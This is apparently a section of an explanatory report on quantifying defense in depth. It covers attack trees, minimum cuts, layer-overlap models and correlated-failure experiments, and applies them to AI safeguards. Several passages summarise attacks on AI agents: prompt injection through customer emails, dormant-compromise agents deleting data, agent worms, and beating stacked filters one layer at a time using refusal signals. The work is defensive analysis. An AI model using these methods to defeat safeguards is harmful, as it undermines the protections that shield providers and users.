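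The flowchart grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case, but it is usually compact in practice. An analyst can also separately solve any part of the diagram that shares no steps with the rest. The simple calculation still works for some measures, such as the skill an attack requires. An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, so counting that step twice doesn't change the answer. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues found no efficient method for diagrams that have shared steps and also require some steps to happen in a particular order.

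### What the defender spends and what the attacker pays

A company with a limited budget needs to know which countermeasures raise the attacker's cost the most for what they cost. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) calculates the trade-off between the defender's cost and the attacker's cost for the whole tree. The defender chooses a set of countermeasures, and the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works. The result is a Pareto front, a list of the options where the defender can't raise the attacker's cost without spending more, or spend less without lowering the attacker's cost.

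In one example from the paper, an attacker can choose between two routes that cost 5 and 10. The defender can block the cheaper route for 4, the more expensive one for 8, or both for 12. With no defense, the attack costs 5. Blocking the cheaper route raises that to 10, and blocking both leaves the attacker no route. Blocking only the more expensive route leaves the attack cost at 5, so that option isn't on the Pareto front. Similarly, a company that improves its filters while trusted accounts remain easy to steal is blocking the harder route and leaving the easier one open.

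Copae and colleagues also analysed a tree about stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. One phishing attack, which tricks the victim into revealing login details, can supply both the username and the password. They first calculated costs the simple way, as if the thief had to phish twice, and then correctly, using a binary decision diagram. The costs have no particular unit.

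| Point on the Pareto front | Simple calculation: defender spends, attacker pays | Correct calculation: defender spends, attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 0, 90 | 0, 80 |
| Some countermeasures | 30, 150 | 20, 90 |
| Most expensive useful set | 50, 165 | 50, 140 |

The mistake would lead the defender to buy the wrong protection. The cheapest attack is through online banking and costs the thief 80, but the simple calculation puts it at the cash machine. By that calculation, spending 30 to cover the keypad raises the thief's cost from 90 to 150, but the thief still pays only 80 after the defender buys the cover.

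The correct method took roughly 1,000 seconds on randomly generated diagrams of 300 to 325 nodes, while the simple calculation took about a thousandth of a second on trees of similar size. The correct method is still fast enough for most purposes, because the published trees that Copae and colleagues found mostly had 25 to 50 nodes. A bigger obstacle for AI safeguards is that a countermeasure in this model either blocks a step completely or, if the attacker can disable it, not at all. The model therefore can't represent a filter that stops 80% of attacks, and Copae and colleagues leave unreliable countermeasures to future work.

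Attackers can also do harm without reaching the root. Someone who gets three useful answers before a monitor closes the account has gained something, even if the full plan needed ten. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, 2023) account for such partial success by assigning damage to intermediate nodes as well as the root. They then calculate the most damage an attacker can do with a given budget. In their example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. With a budget of 1, the best option is a cyberattack that does $200,000 of damage. A budget of 3 also pays for breaking down a door, which adds $10,000. With a budget of 5, the best option is to skip the cyberattack, break in and blow up the production robot, which does $310,000 of damage in total.

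They prove that even the simplest version of this problem is NP-complete by relating it to the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. No known method solves every large case quickly. Still, for trees without shared steps, their bottom-up method cut computing time in their tests from hours to less than a tenth of a second. When branches share steps, they use integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, but this works only if every step is certain to succeed. They leave open the case where shared steps may fail, which is the case for most AI safeguards.

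### Trees for AI systems

Researchers have recently started to build such trees for AI products. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, read files and send messages for its user. In its hypothetical scenario, a software developer lets the agent answer customer emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email to make the agent reveal other customers' records. The root of the tree is an AND node because the attacker has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out.

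They then added a sandbox, an isolated environment that cuts the agent's commands off from the network. The risk stayed at 9, the top of their scale, because the agent's email and chat tools ran outside the sandbox and either was enough to get the data out. The risk fell to 3 only after they also limited whom the agent could email and removed suspicious web addresses from its chat messages. Each control closes a different branch of an OR node, so omitting any one leaves the attacker an easy way through. The chance of manipulating the agent remained high throughout, since reading customers' emails is part of its job. All the protection came from making it harder to get the data out, which is the other half of the AND node.

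*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds attack-defense trees for a medical assistant that uses a language model and patients' health records. It rates each step with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The system's scores for ease of exploitation go up to about 3.9. On the prompt injection path, the attacker first has to gain control of what reaches the model, in any of five ways, and then get the model to follow malicious instructions. Without added defenses, the path scored 3.89. Hardening one of the five ways in helped little, because the attacker could use another. Hardening all five lowered the score to 1.62, while protecting only the injection step lowered it to 2.22. Doing both and also requiring human approval for important actions left the score at 1.62.

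This last result follows from the scoring rule, so it isn't evidence that the extra safeguards were redundant. Nagaraja and Bahsi, like Van hamme and colleagues, give an AND node the value of its hardest step instead of multiplying. For probabilities, this amounts to assuming that the layers' misses overlap completely. In the tree for the AI service, the rule would put the filtered route at 10%, the pass rate of its strongest layer, whereas multiplying gives 1%. The rule is a sensible precaution if nobody has measured the overlap, but it can't show whether layers compound. Nagaraja and Bahsi also leave alerts and logging out of the score because, they argue, these don't make a single successful attack harder. Account monitoring would therefore add nothing to the score, although it may be what stops a long series of attempts.

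At OR nodes, both studies use the value of the easiest option, which errs in the other direction. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may underestimate the risk when several moderately easy paths exist. They suggest looking at the full set of paths as well as the easiest one.

### Missing branches and uncertain numbers

A tree contains only the attacks that its creators thought of. If the AI company had forgotten about stolen accounts, its tree would have shown a risk of 1% instead of 5.95%, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error. A missing alternative can only make the estimate too low. Schneier recommended asking other people to add attacks to the tree, possibly over several months, and accepted that one might still be forgotten. Van hamme and colleagues check their tree against public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, which helps with known methods.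 When a new method is discovered, the tree's structure makes it easy to see which goals the method affects.

The numbers at the leaves are often guesses. Van hamme and colleagues rely on expert judgement and use only three levels, low, moderate and high, to avoid suggesting more precision than they have. Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow scores from published software flaws that resemble each step, adapting the nearest equivalent when none matches. Many of their attack paths have the same overall severity, about 7.5 out of 10, so they advise using the scores to compare defences rather than as absolute measures of risk.

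Some guesses affect the total much more than others. If the input filter in the AI example actually has a pass rate of 40% instead of 20%, the total rises from 5.95% to 6.9%. If the true chance of a stolen account is 15% instead of 5%, the total rises to almost 16%. The chance of a stolen account is the most important number in the tree but also one of the least certain, because the company can measure the filter's pass rate by sending it test attacks but has no equally simple test for how often criminals will steal an account.

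The meaning of a node can also be unclear. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) criticises attack-defense trees for "semantic overload", where one symbol stands for several kinds of thing, especially at defence nodes. For example, a node labelled "output filter" could mean that the company owns a filter, that the filter is running, or that it stops the attack.

Analysts also have to make sure that all the probabilities use the same unit, such as a single attempt or a year of one attacker's activity. The 1% for the filtered route might describe a single attempt, while the 5% for a stolen account describes everything one attacker does in a year. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts through the filters before the company closes the account has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The filtered route would then be much more likely to succeed than the stolen account,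 and the company should improve its filters and monitoring first.

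## Attack graphs, minimum cuts and the attacker's cost

An attack graph shows the steps an attacker can take towards a goal, whereas an attack-defense tree breaks the goal into parts. Each point in the graph is a position the attacker can reach, such as control of one computer, and each arrow is a step from one position to the next. A route is any chain of steps from the start to the goal. Routes can split and rejoin, so a layer that guards several routes appears in the graph only once. This makes it easier to see which layer to improve, and analysts can use fast methods that mathematicians developed for road and pipeline networks.

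### Cheapest routes and minimum cuts

Even a small system can have several attack routes. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) describes a network with a router, a workstation and a database. An outsider can attack the database directly, through the router, through the workstation, or through the router and then the workstation. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing describe security teams drawing much larger graphs by hand on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. The three researchers instead had a computer build the graph by searching a description of the network for every sequence of steps that ends in a successful attack. The graph covers every attack possible in the description but, like an attack tree, it misses anything its creators left out.

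Each step has a cost to the attacker, such as money, hours of work or a number of tries. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost route, just as navigation software finds the shortest way through a road network. The defender looks for the minimum cut, which is the lowest-cost set of steps to block so that no route to the goal remains. The defender's cost of closing a step completely differs from the attacker's cost of getting past that layer, so the two problems use different costs.

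The max-flow min-cut theorem makes it much easier for the defender to find the minimum cut. Suppose each step is a pipe whose capacity is the cost of blocking that step. The theorem says that the most water that can flow from the start to the goal equals the cost of the minimum cut. The flow can't be more than this, because all the water has to pass through the pipes in the cut, but surprisingly the maximum is never less. Computers can calculate the maximum flow quickly even for large networks, and the pipes that limit it show which steps to block.

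### A service with two routes

Suppose people can reach an AI model in two ways. Members of the public have to get past an input filter and an output filter. Partner companies skip the input filter, but their accounts are vetted, and the same output filter checks the answers they receive.

| Layer | Attacker's cost to get past it | Company's cost to block the step |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 4 | 5 |
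| Account vetting | 2 | 3 |
| Output filter | 6 | 7 |

The public route costs an attacker 4 + 6 = 10 and the partner route costs 2 + 6 = 8, so the attacker will pose as a partner. If the company doubles the cost of getting past the input filter, the public route rises to 14, but the partner route still costs 8. If the company instead adds 3 to the cost of getting past the output filter, the routes cost 13 and 11, so the attacker's minimum cost rises to 11.

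To close both routes, the company can block either the output filter's step for 7 or the other two steps for 5 + 3 = 8. The minimum cut is therefore the output filter's step. If the steps were water pipes, pipes with capacities of 5 and 3 would run into a pipe with a capacity of 7, and only 7 units could get through. If blocking the output filter's step cost 9, the minimum cut would be the other two steps, the input filter and vetting.

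A company can block a step completely by closing its partner programme, for example, or by refusing all questions on a topic. Improving a filter usually just makes the attack more expensive. Researchers call the general problem network interdiction. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, gives the standard version, in which the defender has a limited budget and chooses which steps to reinforce:

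maximise, over the defender's choices, the minimum over all routes of Σ(c + d × x).

Here c is a step's original cost to the attacker, d is the extra cost if the defender reinforces it, and x is 1 for a reinforced step and 0 otherwise. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (2020) cites a 1977 version of the problem in which the defender pays for each unit of extra cost.

That version gives the company a better plan. Suppose 5, 3 and 7 are now the prices of adding 1 to the attacker's cost at each layer. The company should start with vetting, which is the cheapest layer to improve and is on the route the attacker would take. After it has spent 6, both routes cost the attacker 10. It then has to raise both routes together, which costs 7 per unit at the output filter or 8 at the other two layers combined, so the price of each further unit is the cost of the minimum cut,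 7. Raising the attacker's cost from 8 to 11 this way takes 6 + 7 = 13, compared with 21 for doing it all at the output filter.

When several routes tie for the lowest cost, reinforcing only one of them doesn't raise the attacker's minimum cost. Yeh also warns that parts of two lowest-cost routes can combine into another with the same cost, so a defender who studies only one route may wrongly think they have blocked the attacker. *Game theoretic APT defense* reports that, on published attack graphs for robots, an optimised defence did much better than simple rules based on the shortest or easiest route.

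Like the simplest attack trees, the minimum cut ignores partial success. *Minimum Vertex Cut with Reachable Set (MVCRS) Problem for Suppressing Botnet Propagation* makes this criticism about malicious software that spreads between household devices, where a minimum cut may leave many devices infected. In the AI service, blocking the attacker at the output filter would stop the dangerous answers, but an impostor could still have a partner account and any confidential documents that come with it.

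### Cuts for AI agents

Minimum cuts have a more direct use with AI agents, which act through tools such as email and file storage. *PACE* (2026) represents each proposed tool call as a graph in which untrusted or protected data can reach the action only through the call's inputs, such as the address and text of an email. A guard can either stop the action itself or secure every input that carries such data, since a single unsecured one leaves a route open. *PACE* proves that its method chooses the minimum-cost cut. But it also finds that when the model chose the call, securing the inputs is rarely both possible and lower in cost than stopping the action, so in most of those cases the calculation has no advantage over simply stopping it.

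*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents that carry a dormant compromise and later start deleting data across many machines. It shows that one reliable authorisation gate outside the agents would cut every route. If the defender can't guarantee such a gate, they must combine controls, for instance by isolating the channels that might trigger the agents and stopping the compromise from spreading between them.

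*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), on malicious instructions that spread between agents, weights each cut by how much it inconveniences users. For example, an agent might still be allowed to write ordinary files as long as no highly capable model reads the ones with untrusted content. Finding the least disruptive set of cuts is NP-hard in general. A more basic problem is that an agent system may have infinitely many dangerous routes, so designers can't list them all in advance. The paper instead uses a fixed place to cut for each type of file or memory.

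### Repeated weaknesses

The costs in the two-route example assume that getting past one filter doesn't help with the next. Suppose instead that an attacker can get past both filters by exploiting one weakness at a cost of 6. The cost of the public route then falls from 10 to 6, below the partner route's 8. Someone using the ordinary calculation would still choose to improve vetting, but that would no longer make any difference to the attacker.

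In *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, Mell, Shook and Harang (2016) give each type of weakness a colour. They assume that an attacker who can exploit a weakness on one computer can also exploit it on others, so using the same colour again takes no extra effort. They measure a network's depth by its shortest colour path, the route that requires the fewest different weaknesses. They measure its width by the minimum colour cut, the smallest set of weaknesses that a defender could fix to close every route. A good network is deep and narrow. Its layers should also be strong, but Mell and colleagues left strength out because it is difficult to measure accurately. A route with three weaknesses that are trivial to exploit therefore counts as deeper than a route with two that are very difficult to exploit.

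Standard methods can get both measures wrong. Suppose one route crosses three layers with three different weaknesses, while another crosses four layers with only two weaknesses, each occurring twice. The ordinary shortest path is the three-layer route, although the four-layer route requires less of the attacker. Now suppose the defender could close every route by blocking either two steps with different weaknesses or three steps with the same weakness. The ordinary minimum cut is the set of two steps, although a single fix would block the other three.

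Repetition also makes both problems NP-hard. In an ordinary graph, a program needs to store only the lowest-cost route to each position, because the route taken doesn't affect the cost of the remaining steps. When weaknesses repeat, a higher-cost start may be worthwhile because it gives the attacker something to reuse later, so the program may have to track a huge number of combinations.

Mell and colleagues prove this by connecting their measures to set cover, a known hard problem. One of their examples is equivalent to a thief who has to get through three doors. One key opens the first and third doors, another opens the first and second, and another opens only the second. Two keys are enough here, but finding the fewest keys needed can be much harder when there are many doors and keys.

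Mell and colleagues therefore tried approximate methods on random graphs with ten layers of 100 points each, and on graphs that imitate industrial control systems. To estimate depth, a program first looks for places the attacker can reach by reusing weaknesses, and only then tries new ones. This took 0.3 seconds on a laptop when there were 300 different weaknesses. To estimate width, the program finds an ordinary minimum cut, removes the most common weakness in it, and repeats until no route remains. The researchers found these methods fast and effective. For depth, the ordinary shortest path gave much the same results only when there were nearly as many weaknesses as points in the graph, so that few weaknesses repeated. The shortest path is therefore likely to be a poor guide for a company whose filters all build on one model.

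Later work has improved estimates of width. Al Ghazo and Kumar (2023), in *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks*, treat positions that an attacker can move between in both directions as one group. Their program works backwards from the goal, counts the different weaknesses at each boundary between groups, and chooses the boundary with the fewest. On a computer network and a water treatment plant, it was as accurate as an exact method and more than 65 times faster.

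An AI service with five or ten layers hardly needs such shortcuts. The difficulty is finding out which layers share a weakness, which the colour methods assume is already known. Once a company knows this, repetition can also help it, because repairing one shared weakness restores several layers at once. In the two-route example, that repair would bring the public route back up to 10.

### Blocking and delaying

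Layers can protect a system without stopping attackers permanently. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes a blockade, which aims to stop every attacker from getting past all the layers, from a delay strategy, in which attackers will eventually break each layer but the defender has time to find and remove them.

In a blockade, suppose there are n independent layers, each with a miss rate of p, and N attackers who each try once. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is

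1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

If each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, five layers keep the chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers gets through to about 1%. Eight layers do the same for a million attackers. The defender needs only three more layers for a thousand times as many attackers, which Lohn considers a reason for optimism.

This optimistic result depends heavily on the layers being independent. Lohn represents overlap between layers with a factor that multiplies the joint miss rate each time the defender adds a layer. With a factor of 5, each additional layer misses half of the attacks that reach it instead of a tenth, so the defender would need 15 layers instead of five to hold off the 1,000 attackers.

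Similarity among attackers has the opposite effect in Lohn's model. It makes it less likely that anybody gets through, because a layer that stops one attacker will probably stop the others too. But if somebody does get through, many others probably can as well, and people who find a jailbreak often share it. Similar attackers are therefore less reassuring for an AI company that worries about the total number of successful attacks.

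A delay strategy depends instead on how fast attackers break layers and how fast the defender repairs them. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find and break each layer, and the company needs ten days to notice and repair a broken one. In Lohn's model, the number of broken layers levels off at 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so a system with more than five layers always has at least one working, even though each repair takes five times as long as each break. But the number of layers needed rises in proportion to the number of attackers, so ten such attackers would require more than 50. Lohn concludes that organisations with many attackers can't rely on repairing layers as fast as attackers break them.

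This calculation assumes that the company can still notice a layer after the attacker has moved on. If attackers cover their tracks, the company has to catch them while they are working on a layer. The chance that an attacker gets through all n layers undetected is then

e^(−nt/d),

where t is the time each layer takes to break and d is the average time to detection. With six layers that take an hour each and an average detection time of two hours, the chance is e⁻³, or 5%. Doubling the number of layers lowers it to about 0.25%, and so does making each layer take twice as long or detecting attackers twice as fast. These layers compound even though every one of them fails eventually. If nobody is watching, they only make the attacker late.

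### When costs multiply and when they add

Suppose three independent layers each let through one try in 100. An attacker who can see only whether the whole attempt succeeded has to get past all three layers in the same try, which takes a million tries on average (100 × 100 × 100). If the attacker can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions, each layer takes about 100 tries and the total is about 300. Similarly, a lock with three dials is much easier to open if it clicks whenever one of them is in the right position, because each dial can be set separately.

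The cost falls this far only if the attacker knows which layer refused an attempt and the solution for one layer keeps working alongside the others. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) showed in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that this can happen with AI safeguards, by defeating a stack of filters layer by layer. But the solutions don't always work together. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter might confuse the model so much that its answer is useless.

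A company should therefore avoid revealing which layer refused a request. All refusals should have the same wording. Timing can also reveal the layer, because an attacker can easily tell an input filter that refuses immediately from an output filter that cuts off an answer halfway through. Partial secrecy still helps. If the attacker can recognise refusals by only one of the three layers, solving that layer takes about 100 tries and getting past the other two together takes about 10,000. The total is only about 1% of the million tries needed when the attacker can't recognise any layer's refusals, but it is more than 30 times the 300 needed when the attacker can recognise all of them.

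Secrecy makes the service worse for ordinary users, who learn less about why it refused them and may wait longer for an answer. Secrecy also does little against an attacker who can practise on a copy of the filter, for instance because the company uses one that anybody can download.

The route costs in the two-route example are sums, so they describe an attacker who can deal with each layer separately. If the attacker has to pass every layer in a single try, an analyst should multiply probabilities instead. *New solution approaches for the maximum-reliability stochastic network interdiction problem* (2017) explains how logarithms let an analyst use the same route-finding methods in this case. A layer that lets through one try in 100 has a length of 2, because 100 is 10². Three such layers have a total length of 6, which corresponds to one success in a million tries. The shortest route is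 the one most likely to succeed. The conversion doesn't work if the defender can make a step impossible, because zero has no logarithm.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

A company with a fixed budget must decide how many layers to split it between. Lohn assumes that better layers cost more and that no layer is perfect. In one of Lohn's examples, the best choice is a modest number of medium-strength layers. A simpler version of this model shows why. Suppose a layer's price is inversely proportional to its miss rate, and the budget is just enough to buy one layer that misses 10% of attacks.

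| Number of layers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate, independent misses | Joint miss rate, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |

If the layers fail independently, four mediocre layers let through about a quarter as many attacks as one good layer. Splitting the budget among more than four layers lets more attacks through, and with ten layers none of them would stop anything. If the layers all miss the same attacks, the company should buy only one.

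In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) accepts that diminishing returns often favour spreading a budget across layers, because the first improvements to a neglected layer are usually cheaper than further improvements to a strong one. But Delaney argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no collection of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out government hackers who knew of a flaw that nobody had fixed. *Strategies for Combating Sophisticated Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion about industrial control systems from cases such as Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, and recommends concentrating on the weakest link.

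The better choice depends on how common such attackers are. Suppose the four layers in the table each miss 40% of ordinary attacks and every attack by an expert, while the single strong layer misses 10% of both. The four weak layers let through fewer attacks overall only if experts make less than about 8% of the attempts. If one expert success could be catastrophic, the company might prefer the strong layer even when experts are much rarer. Delaney's argument also assumes that the company can build a strong layer. If experts get past the expensive filter 90% of the time, concentrating the budget on it gains very little.

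Readers of the post objected to the comparison. Chris Leong replied that putting six children in front of a tank doesn't count as defence in depth. zeshen wrote that safety engineers use the Swiss cheese model to explain why even an excellent barrier needs another one behind it, not to justify weaker barriers. Delaney answered that limited resources still force a choice between a few stronger layers and many weaker ones. The engineers' rule is sound when a company can add a layer without changing the others. The company faces Delaney's choice when layers need the same staff, or when engineers have to make them more lenient to limit false alarms.

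Delaney also warns that extra layers make a system more complex and can interfere with each other. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, saw such interference when they ran two ordinary antivirus programs on the same computer and gave them standard test files. Running the programs together caused protection to fail in about 25% of the tests.

A simulation of an industrial control network gives Delaney some support. In *Defense-in-depth vs. Critical Component Defense for Industrial Control Systems* (Fielder, Li and Hankin, 2016), a simulated attacker and defender adapted to each other, and on each turn the attacker could either attack or improve its methods. Spreading basic protection across the network worked best against an attacker who used simple methods and attacked on 85% of turns. Against a more patient attacker, who spent 39% of turns on improvements, concentrating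 protection on the most valuable part of the network worked better. But that defence made frequent, simple attacks on the other parts attractive again, so neither side had one best strategy. When all the parts were about equally valuable, spreading protection was best even against the patient attacker.

The simulation's rules somewhat favour concentration. An attack succeeds at a point whenever its level is higher than that of the best control there, so several weaker controls at the same point can't add up to a strong one. An attacker with advanced methods is also certain to pass each weakly defended point, as Delaney's argument assumes.

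Fielder and colleagues then removed some connections so that every route to the most valuable equipment passed through one server. The best defence was now to protect that server, because this also protected everything behind it. In the two-route AI service, both routes pass through the output filter. A company that wants one especially strong layer should put it there, since an equally strong input filter would do nothing about an attacker with a partner account.

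## Laboratory tests of layered security products

All the calculations so far depend on how much the layers' misses overlap. The most direct way to measure this overlap is to run several layers on the same attacks and count how many attacks get past more than one. Researchers ran this kind of test on separately written computer programs in the 1980s, and testing laboratories later ran it on firewalls and antivirus products.

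### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, the voting method that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Airbus was already using a pair of such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft when Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

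Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

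Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The 1,255 joint failures were about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

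Shared teaching at one university doesn't explain the overlap, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes two ways that programs failed together. In some cases, programmers had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. In other cases, the same input triggered different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Two AI filters could likewise miss the same attack for different reasons, so an engineer who finds no common flaw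 in them hasn't shown that they fail independently.

Majority voting among three programs still eliminated about 94% of failures. Groups of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the students' individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on about one in a million. Part of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which was responsible for half of all the failures.

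### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, without the strict development process that the method requires. They also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

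Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The UCLA specification also prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programs had little room to differ. The 27 programs, which critics had called poor in quality, failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. One programmer whose program failed on some of the same inputs as a novice's had more than ten years of professional experience.

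The strongest reply was a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. Their paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 programs from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, also found that the failures were not independent. Voting in groups of three reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

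Knight and Leveson had concluded that estimates based on independence could be far too optimistic, but not that N-version programming was useless. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, judged that several versions were still more reliable than one good version, and cost-effective in the long run. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, pointed out that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. US aviation regulators, for instance, want critical aircraft systems to fail at most once in a billion hours, and testing one system for that long would take more than 100,000 years.

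Recent experiments with AI-written programs have given similar results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the launch experiment with 48 such programs. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Many of the programs calculated the wrong circle around three points, and voting helped little when two of the three shared this mistake. Using different programming languages often didn't help either. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

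Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when one model had written all five. The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle.

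### The NSS Labs study

Voting programs are only a rough guide to security layers, because any one layer can stop an attack. NSS Labs, a testing company, measured how often real security products missed the same attacks. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analysed the company's results for 37 products from 24 vendors.

Thirteen of the products were endpoint products, such as antivirus programs, which run on the computer they protect. The others were network devices, either firewalls or intrusion prevention systems, which inspect traffic before it reaches the computer. The engineers sent each product exploits, pieces of code or data that take advantage of a software flaw. They used 43 exploits for the endpoint products, 1,486 for the network devices in 2012, and 1,711 for the firewalls in 2013. They had checked that every exploit worked, for instance that it gave the attacker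 control of the target computer.

Frei then worked out which exploits would have got past both products in each of 606 pairs. Only 19 pairs (3%) stopped every exploit, but the average miss rate was much lower with a second product. For network devices, it fell from 5.8% to 0.8%, so the second device stopped about 86% of the exploits that the first one missed. For endpoint products, it fell from 45.4% to 26.0%.

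The predictions in this table come from multiplying the two products' own miss rates and averaging over all the pairs in a test.

| Products in the pair | Average miss rate of one product | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoint products, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 1.3 |
| Two intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 2.6 |
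| Two firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 1.4 |
| Two firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 5.8 |

For pairs of network devices from different tests, such as a firewall and an intrusion prevention system, the ratio was between 2.2 and 2.8.

The endpoint products have the lowest ratio and the 2013 firewalls the highest, but solving the two-layer formula for correlation, using the averages, gives roughly 0.2 for both. The firewalls' ratio is much higher because the same correlation raises the ratio more when individual miss rates are low.

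Multiplying the devices' miss rates gave too low a prediction for 91% of all pairs, and for these pairs the measured rate averaged 6.1 times the prediction. This average is higher than any ratio in the table because it weights every pair equally, including pairs of excellent devices with tiny predicted rates. The table compares average miss rates, which depend mostly on the weaker devices.

The largest error was a factor of 87, which results from multiplying miss rates when two devices miss exactly the same 17 of 1,486 exploits (1,486 ÷ 17 ≈ 87). The 16 intrusion prevention systems came from only 10 vendors. Four of them missed 17 exploits each, with the same spread across the 20 software makers that Frei lists, so they may well have been different models running the same detection software. If all four missed the same exploits, excluding the six pairs they form would lower the average from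 6.1 to about 5.2. A buyer might also gain little from adding a second device that misses the same exploits as the first.

A good single product can also miss fewer exploits than a typical pair. The best endpoint product missed 9 of the 43 exploits, or 21%, while the average pair missed 26%. Among the 2013 firewalls, however, the average pair missed about half as many exploits as the best single firewall.

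### Eight exploits that passed nine firewalls

Eight of the 1,711 exploits in the 2013 test got past all nine firewalls. They worked against widely used software, including a web browser and a media plug-in. Frei compared this with a model in which each firewall independently misses 4% of exploits, the group's average. Under that model, the expected number that get past all nine is 1,711 × 0.04⁹, or less than one billionth.

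To predict how many exploits would pass a given number of devices, Frei used a simplified model that gives every firewall the same miss rate. This is unrealistic, since the worst firewall missed five times as many exploits as the best, but it can't explain the result. For a given average, the product of nine miss rates is highest when they are all equal, so using each firewall's own rate would make the prediction even lower. Frei didn't use this model for the pairs.

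The nine firewalls together missed 0.47% of the exploits, compared with 0.87% for an average pair. Adding seven firewalls to a pair therefore cut the joint miss rate only by about half, much as in the beta-factor model, where a shared cause sets a floor. The 2012 tests had no such floor, since no exploit passed more than 6 of the 8 firewalls or 11 of the 16 intrusion prevention systems. Either full set would have stopped every exploit tested.

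### Why the products missed the same exploits

Frei attributes the overlap to shared threat intelligence. Most vendors learn about new attacks from the same sources, so an exploit missing from those sources is likely to be missed by many products. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, for example by comparing vendors that used the same sources with vendors that didn't.

Antivirus vendors share information on a large scale. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious programs in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*. They used VirusTotal, a service that passes submitted samples to all participating vendors. This sharing improves detection across the engines. It could also make their remaining misses more alike, because the vendors all learn from the submitted samples and may all lack those that nobody submits.

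The results also fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some attacks are hard for every layer. No engine in the study detected all the samples, and even the ten best engines missed the hardest ones at least half the time on average. If products miss the same attacks mainly because their vendors share intelligence, a company should look for a vendor with its own sources, but if some attacks are just hard to recognise, it needs a product that detects them differently.

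### Limits of the NSS Labs study

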